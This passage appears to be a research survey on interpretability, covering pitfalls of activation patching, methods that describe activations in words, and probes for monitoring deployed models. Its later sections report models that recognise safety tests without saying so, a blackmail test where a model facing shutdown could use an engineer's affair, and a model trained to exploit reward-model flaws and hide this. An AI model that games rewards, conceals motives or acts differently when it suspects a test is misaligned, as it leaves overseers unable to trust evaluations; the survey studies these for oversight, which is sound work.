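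The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. Patching along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, but the third neuron still has its old value of 1. The difference in the first neuron set the size of the patch, and the second neuron carried the patch's effect to the output.

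Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. They trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in the neurons of an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and once in the residual stream just after that MLP. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this MLP to the task. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

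| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has many disconnected directions because its second matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

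The direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of test. No part of the stream is disconnected from every later layer, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers' queries don't read. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would be identical) with the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. They therefore don't reject DAS, but they trust it more in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through the stream.

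Their analysis may also explain why ROME could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them. At many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit was approximately equivalent to changing the MLP's activation along one direction. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost vanished. An edit could therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

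### The developers of DAS reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree that such directions will be common in MLPs. They reject the word "illusion" because they regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the direction of the third neuron is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, this vector was not rescaled to length 1, which the patching formula assumes. Once rescaled, it gives 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same two steps, so the test doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this tiny network.

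Wu and colleagues' criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiments is stronger. An interchange accuracy of 4.2% is very low for a model that gets 91.6% of the original answers right, and Wu and colleagues interpret it as a failure to find any relevant structure. They report about 85% in some of their own work. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for any other fact.

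Makelov and colleagues argued that 46.7% is still large for one component, because three such components could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name-order direction and got similar accuracies, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the dispute is mostly about interpretation. On either view, the 46.7% isn't convincing evidence that the MLP normally carries the order of the names, because replacing its whole activation didn't move the answer towards the wrong name.

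### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table above, one direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the entire stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the change that a whole-activation patch makes, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching only along direction $d$ has the effect

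$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole patch. The effect along one direction can be larger than this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For instance, if $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.21, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

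DAS tends to find such directions because its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to target the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess effect across fourteen models. So a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is not better evidence that the model uses that direction.

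### Planting hidden pathways

It is hard to evaluate a method for detecting patches that succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knows in advance which patches in a real model those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways that they could switch off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

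The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reached on any prompt in the benchmark. The units were therefore silent on all of these prompts and left the model's answers unchanged, but a patch could activate them.

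The pathways came in four types. Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the residual stream. Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64. In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but no longer did so when the pathways were off. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish these from genuine successes.

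One kind of detector measures how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance on the pronoun task in every model, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded through the right one, probably because a planted pathway needs only a small change to the activation, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism can take a larger one.

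Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. Nadaf's library for reward models uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, so a patch the library doesn't flag may still have worked through a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the layers after the patch. It repeats the patched run but clamps each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The score is the loss in logit difference, relative to a typical one:

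$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median of } |\text{LD}| \text{ in natural runs}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much logit difference as the model typically has. A second version first projects each layer's activations onto the directions in which similar natural activations vary, which can also remove unusual combinations. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models on the pronoun task.

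| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijacking | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

The high scores in the first three rows are unsurprising, because those pathways push individual neurons out of range and clamping brings them back. In-range pathways are a harder test, and on these, projection helped in both Pythia models but was near chance in Qwen and GPT-2.

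The experiments also confirmed that DAS tends to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models with any of the first three types, the planted units supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81–100% of its successes. On the is/are task with the same types, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. If such a pathway is easier for DAS to use, high interchange accuracy is not evidence about the model's own mechanism.

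### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then looked for the same warning sign, a successful intervention with an HPC above 1, in the original models. They added the John-and-Mary task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. No whole-activation patch showed the sign in any model, and at most 0.8% of successful ordinary DAS interventions did in any combination of model and task.

They also tried a restricted DAS, which had to avoid both the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the directions in which the activations varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding just one of these high-variance directions left 2,232 successes, none with an HPC above 1. The model may represent the concept in several directions.

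In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes (32%) on the is/are task exceeded the threshold when restricted DAS avoided one high-variance direction, and 47 of 155 (30%) did when it avoided four. All came from patches at the last token. They are only candidates, because the model has no planted pathway that we could switch off to confirm the cause.

The low counts elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the patches that succeeded through the first three types of wrong mechanism, but at most 2.6% of those whose pathways kept neurons in range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention.

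### Backup components

A patch can also make other parts of the model compensate, which hides the importance of the component it replaces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that in factual recall experiments, knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect and partly compensate. The backup name movers in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit are an earlier example.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families when individual attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. One cause was the final layer normalisation, which scales up what remains in the residual stream if removing a head's output makes the stream smaller. Another was a small set of neurons that ordinarily cancel part of a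 head's output, and cancel less when the head is gone.

A small patching effect can therefore mean that other components made up for the loss.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It measures the effects of noising and denoising as changes in logit difference, without dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, and it would be zero if a component's contribution just added to everything else. The interaction was 1 in the earlier AND circuit, where noising A had an effect of 1 and denoising it had none, and −1 in the OR circuit.

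GPT-2 small's strongest name mover had a denoising effect of 2.58 on the indirect object task but a noising effect of only 0.29, an interaction of −2.28. It ranked first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Four of the backup name movers ranked 4–12 by denoising but 15–128 by noising. Denoising, however, largely missed the heads that detect the repeated name, because the corrupted prompts contained three different names and so had no repetition to detect.

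The interaction tends to be larger when the two prompts are less alike. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.51 on the indirect object task with three unrelated names, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Components also interact, so the effect of patching a group can't be predicted from single patches. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, because their outputs then favoured the wrong name.

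Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the four backup heads that most resemble name movers act as backups. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were in place. Another backup head did act as a backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Only patching groups of heads could reveal this difference.

### Can a model report an inserted concept?

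A patched run may also differ from an ordinary one because the model responds to the disturbance itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this that Anthropic ran in 2025. To make an "all caps" vector, the researchers took a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. They told the model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector in only some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

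Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it noticed an injected thought and named the concept. It reported the injection before its output contained any clue to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Some other models did this too, but less often. The results depend partly on what counts as detection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar question, an answer does not count if the model denies noticing an injected thought.

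A model's intermediate layers can show signs of detecting an inserted concept even when its answers deny the insertion. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model's answers denied the insertion. But when the researchers converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into scores for possible next tokens, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

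These experiments show that an insertion can affect later computation in ways the model's answer doesn't reveal. They don't show that models can detect ordinary patches, because the researchers inserted a concept and asked the model about it directly.

### Precautions for patching experiments

These results support patching whole activations between closely matched prompts, which keeps interactions small. None of the successful whole-activation patches in Liu and Chen's unmodified models showed signs of a hidden pathway. But patching between very similar prompts can miss components. For example, if Vaidyanathan and colleagues had swapped the two names instead of using three unrelated ones, noising would have ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. It is therefore useful to check the results with a second, less similar pair of prompts.

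Researchers who use DAS should test the direction on new examples and report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. If patching the whole activation has little effect but patching the direction has a large one, they may have found a hidden pathway. For a direction in an MLP, they can also remove the part that the second matrix ignores, rescale what is left to length 1 and patch again.

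Changing the training loss can also help. Grant and colleagues added a term that pulls patched activations towards natural ones, which reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering interchange accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. On GPT-2's pronoun task, at least 98.5% of DAS successes had relied mainly on the first three types of planted pathway. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways despite the penalty.

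Before concluding that a component is unimportant, researchers should try both noising and denoising, and patch it again with the components likely to compensate for it disabled. They should also measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones and whether later neurons leave their usual ranges, but a normal result on either measure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A patch that works reliably on new prompts is enough to show that a direction can control a model's answer, even if the patch works through a hidden pathway. To claim that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts, researchers also need evidence from unpatched runs, for example that earlier components write to the direction and later ones read from it.

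## Can activations be described in words without choosing a label first?

A probe measures only the property it was trained to detect. The past-tense probe gives a score for tense, so even a perfectly accurate one can't show that the activation also encodes the writer's likely native language. Researchers who don't yet know what to look for need a method that produces a description without a label chosen in advance. Some methods list words from the model's vocabulary, and others generate whole sentences. Sentences can express much more, but they can include claims that have no basis in the activation.

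### Reading the residual stream as words

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own output step, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This method ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token would be if the model stopped at that layer. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, the method assumes that early layers already store information in the form the final layer uses, which is often not true.

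Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the unembedding scores "Paris" by the first number alone. A middle layer stores the city in the second number, giving (0, 1), and a later layer adds the second number to the first, giving (1, 1). The model answers "Paris", but at the middle layer the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0.

The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer that predict the final activation from the intermediate one. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculates a correction from gradients instead:

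$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The derivative gives the effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts keeps the effects an activation usually has and drops those specific to one prompt. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and "Paris" scores 1.

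Because the lens includes later positions, it can show words the model is disposed to use at some point, not just its next token. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The spider-to-ant swap described earlier used the same lens to edit activations, but here the researchers used it only to read them.

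The lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. The lens may also work less well on small models, since the GPT-2 post reports a failed replication.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features instead of using the vocabulary. It approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

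$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the amounts $f_i$ at zero. The list can have about 16,000 to a million features. A language model usually suggests a label for a feature, such as "mentions of living rooms", based on texts that activate that feature.

If these features match the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several probing methods, with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse-autoencoder probe won on 14 datasets, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one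 class was rare or some labels were wrong. These tests all start from a label, so they provide little evidence about whether the features help researchers find something they weren't looking for.

### Describing an activation in a second run

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, have the model describe its own activations by patching them into another prompt. To inspect the token "CEO" in some text, for example, a researcher could proceed as follows:

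1. Run the model on the text and save the residual stream at "CEO".
2. Start a second run on a prompt that repeats words, such as "river → river; seven → seven; ?".
3. Replace the activation at the question mark with the saved one.
4. Let the second run continue and read the text it generates.

The experiment leaves the original run unchanged because it only reads activations from it. It overwrites activations in a separate second run, where the purpose is to change the output. The usual precautions for reading still apply, such as checking that the hook doesn't change the rounding.

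The second prompt determines what kind of description the model gives. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that asks for a description to follow how a model interprets the last word of "Alexander the Great". Early layers produced "Great Britain", later ones produced "the Great Depression", and the model identified the king only after that. Patchscopes used no training data, yet it beat trained probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense and did about as well on five others.

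But the second run can add information that wasn't in the patched activation. If the activation represents France and the output is "Paris", the later layers may have supplied the capital. A correct answer shows that the model can derive the information from the activation, but not that the activation contained it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the question contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds a saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each one:

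$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives each inserted vector the same length as the activation it is added to. The oracle trains on about a million examples in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activation. A researcher can then ask about something the training didn't cover, but still needs to know what to ask.

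One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

It can be hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. Because much of its training is predicting nearby text, it may reconstruct the passage and answer from the text, as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many apparent successes to it. The paper also found that the answers were often too vague to disprove, and confidently false when researchers pressed for detail. In an example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle began discussing the letters in "BANANA" when the model was working on circular arrangements.

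*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, a model that saw the original text but no activations did as well as methods that describe activations in words. Success on those tasks therefore can't show that a method reads anything from inside the model.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) explicitly reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction, which a person can check. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of a passage's gist than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of its details. The method is better suited to recovering the model's input than its conclusions.

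### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that needs neither labels nor questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then back into an activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). If the result is close to the original activation, the text must carry much of the same information. Chalnev (2026) arrived at the idea independently in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* and compares it to translating a sentence into another language and back.

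An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model, an activation verbalizer and an activation reconstructor. The verbalizer gets a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. It generates an explanation, typically four or five short passages. The reconstructor takes only this explanation as input. It contains the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear step that outputs the reconstructed activation.

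Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, AR is the reconstructor, and all activations are first scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

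where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense when given an activation this way, so training starts with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote notes on many text snippets, describing what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the notes. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

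Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. For the open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps its text close to the original style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains by ordinary gradient descent on the new explanations. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

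The target model's weights stay fixed, and the software only reads its activations. But the method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. By contrast, *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* finds that monitoring a small set of words with the Jacobian lens adds almost no overhead while a model generates text.

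### Testing the explanations

Nobody knows everything an activation encodes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could predict some of it. A grader read the explanation and had to identify, for instance, a property of the source text. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On the classification test, however, Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A model that saw the source text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

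The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their passages. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited explanations to test whether the target model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit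 worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled. Unlike generating an explanation, this experiment changes the target model's activations.

Explanations can also suggest a cause that researchers hadn't considered. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

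### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave differently in real use. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it in its answers. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention any suspicion, but an NLA explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

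To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

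| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

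Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding an activation direction that represents being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

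This is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to recognising tests, but the percentages mean little. A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 explanations qualifies, so the result is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts with no awareness would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long answer.

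The Jacobian lens provides some independent support. In Anthropic's alignment tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. But the NLA started as a copy of the same trained model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation.

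### How often the explanations are wrong

NLA explanations often invent details. In the poetry example, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text the target model had read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about general themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named people, places or works and 24% for specific details.

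*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found higher error rates in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support. Lek and colleagues also retrained three NLAs with the standard method and with their own variant, Flow-NLA.

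| Target model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A claim that the preceding text doesn't support may still be accurate about the activation, because explanations often describe what the model expects to come next. Using explanations from the same released NLAs, a judge picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But many of the errors are inventions. For a text about Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen explanation contained three different false names.

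More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate, but in Lek and colleagues' reruns, errors increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, and the accuracy of its claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens or if deleting it does more harm to the reconstruction, but the deletion test is too noisy to settle individual cases. Anthropic recommends relying on recurring themes and confirming them with another method. All of these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model believes or intends.

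### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that reconstruction rewards an explanation for identifying the activation, whether or not the explanation is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor trained on these explanations would learn the swap and recover the activations as well as one trained on accurate explanations, so only the starting examples and the penalty for changing style favour the true words.

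Zhang and Turner tried something close to this. They asked Claude to write false statements for the starting examples, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The false statements usually quoted the last token correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. Training did remove uninformative text. When every starting example ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

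Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated identification from accuracy by using the reconstructor to choose which of two explanations better matched an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false. The second result, from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 points, is hard to distinguish from guessing. The study also treats the NLA's own explanation as the true one, which the error rates above make doubtful.

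Flow-NLA changes which explanations the reconstruction step rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the explanation doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give one answer. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal helps with this, so the verbalizer is rewarded for saying so. Flow-NLA had lower error rates in the table and was about as useful overall, but most claims were still unsupported.

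### Do descriptions help to predict behaviour?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour from realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

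Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools changed some of its answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it or missed the relevant information.

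The descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had an NLA description that explicitly included the causal link. The tools could only read activations. The researchers excluded patching because a predictor that could intervene might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

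## How well do probes monitor deployed models, and can monitoring alter them?

Probes use so little compute that they can score every conversation a deployed model has, and the best ones rank harmful cases above harmless ones about as well as a separate language model does. They catch far fewer harmful cases when the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. Monitoring doesn't change the model or its replies if the scores are only logged, but acting on the scores can change the replies and, through training, the model's weights.

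### Why a probe costs so little

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and judges each conversation. That model has to process all the text itself, so it can double the cost of a service if it is as large as the model it monitors. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a monitor takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying the activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slowed a batch of eight requests by only 0.067%.

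### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a simple classifier could recognise from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probes used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and were tested on conversations from six other datasets.

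The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. Monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 1,000 in a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 and wrongly flag 9,990. That is too many false alarms for an operator to block every flagged conversation, but the operator could send them to a better monitor.

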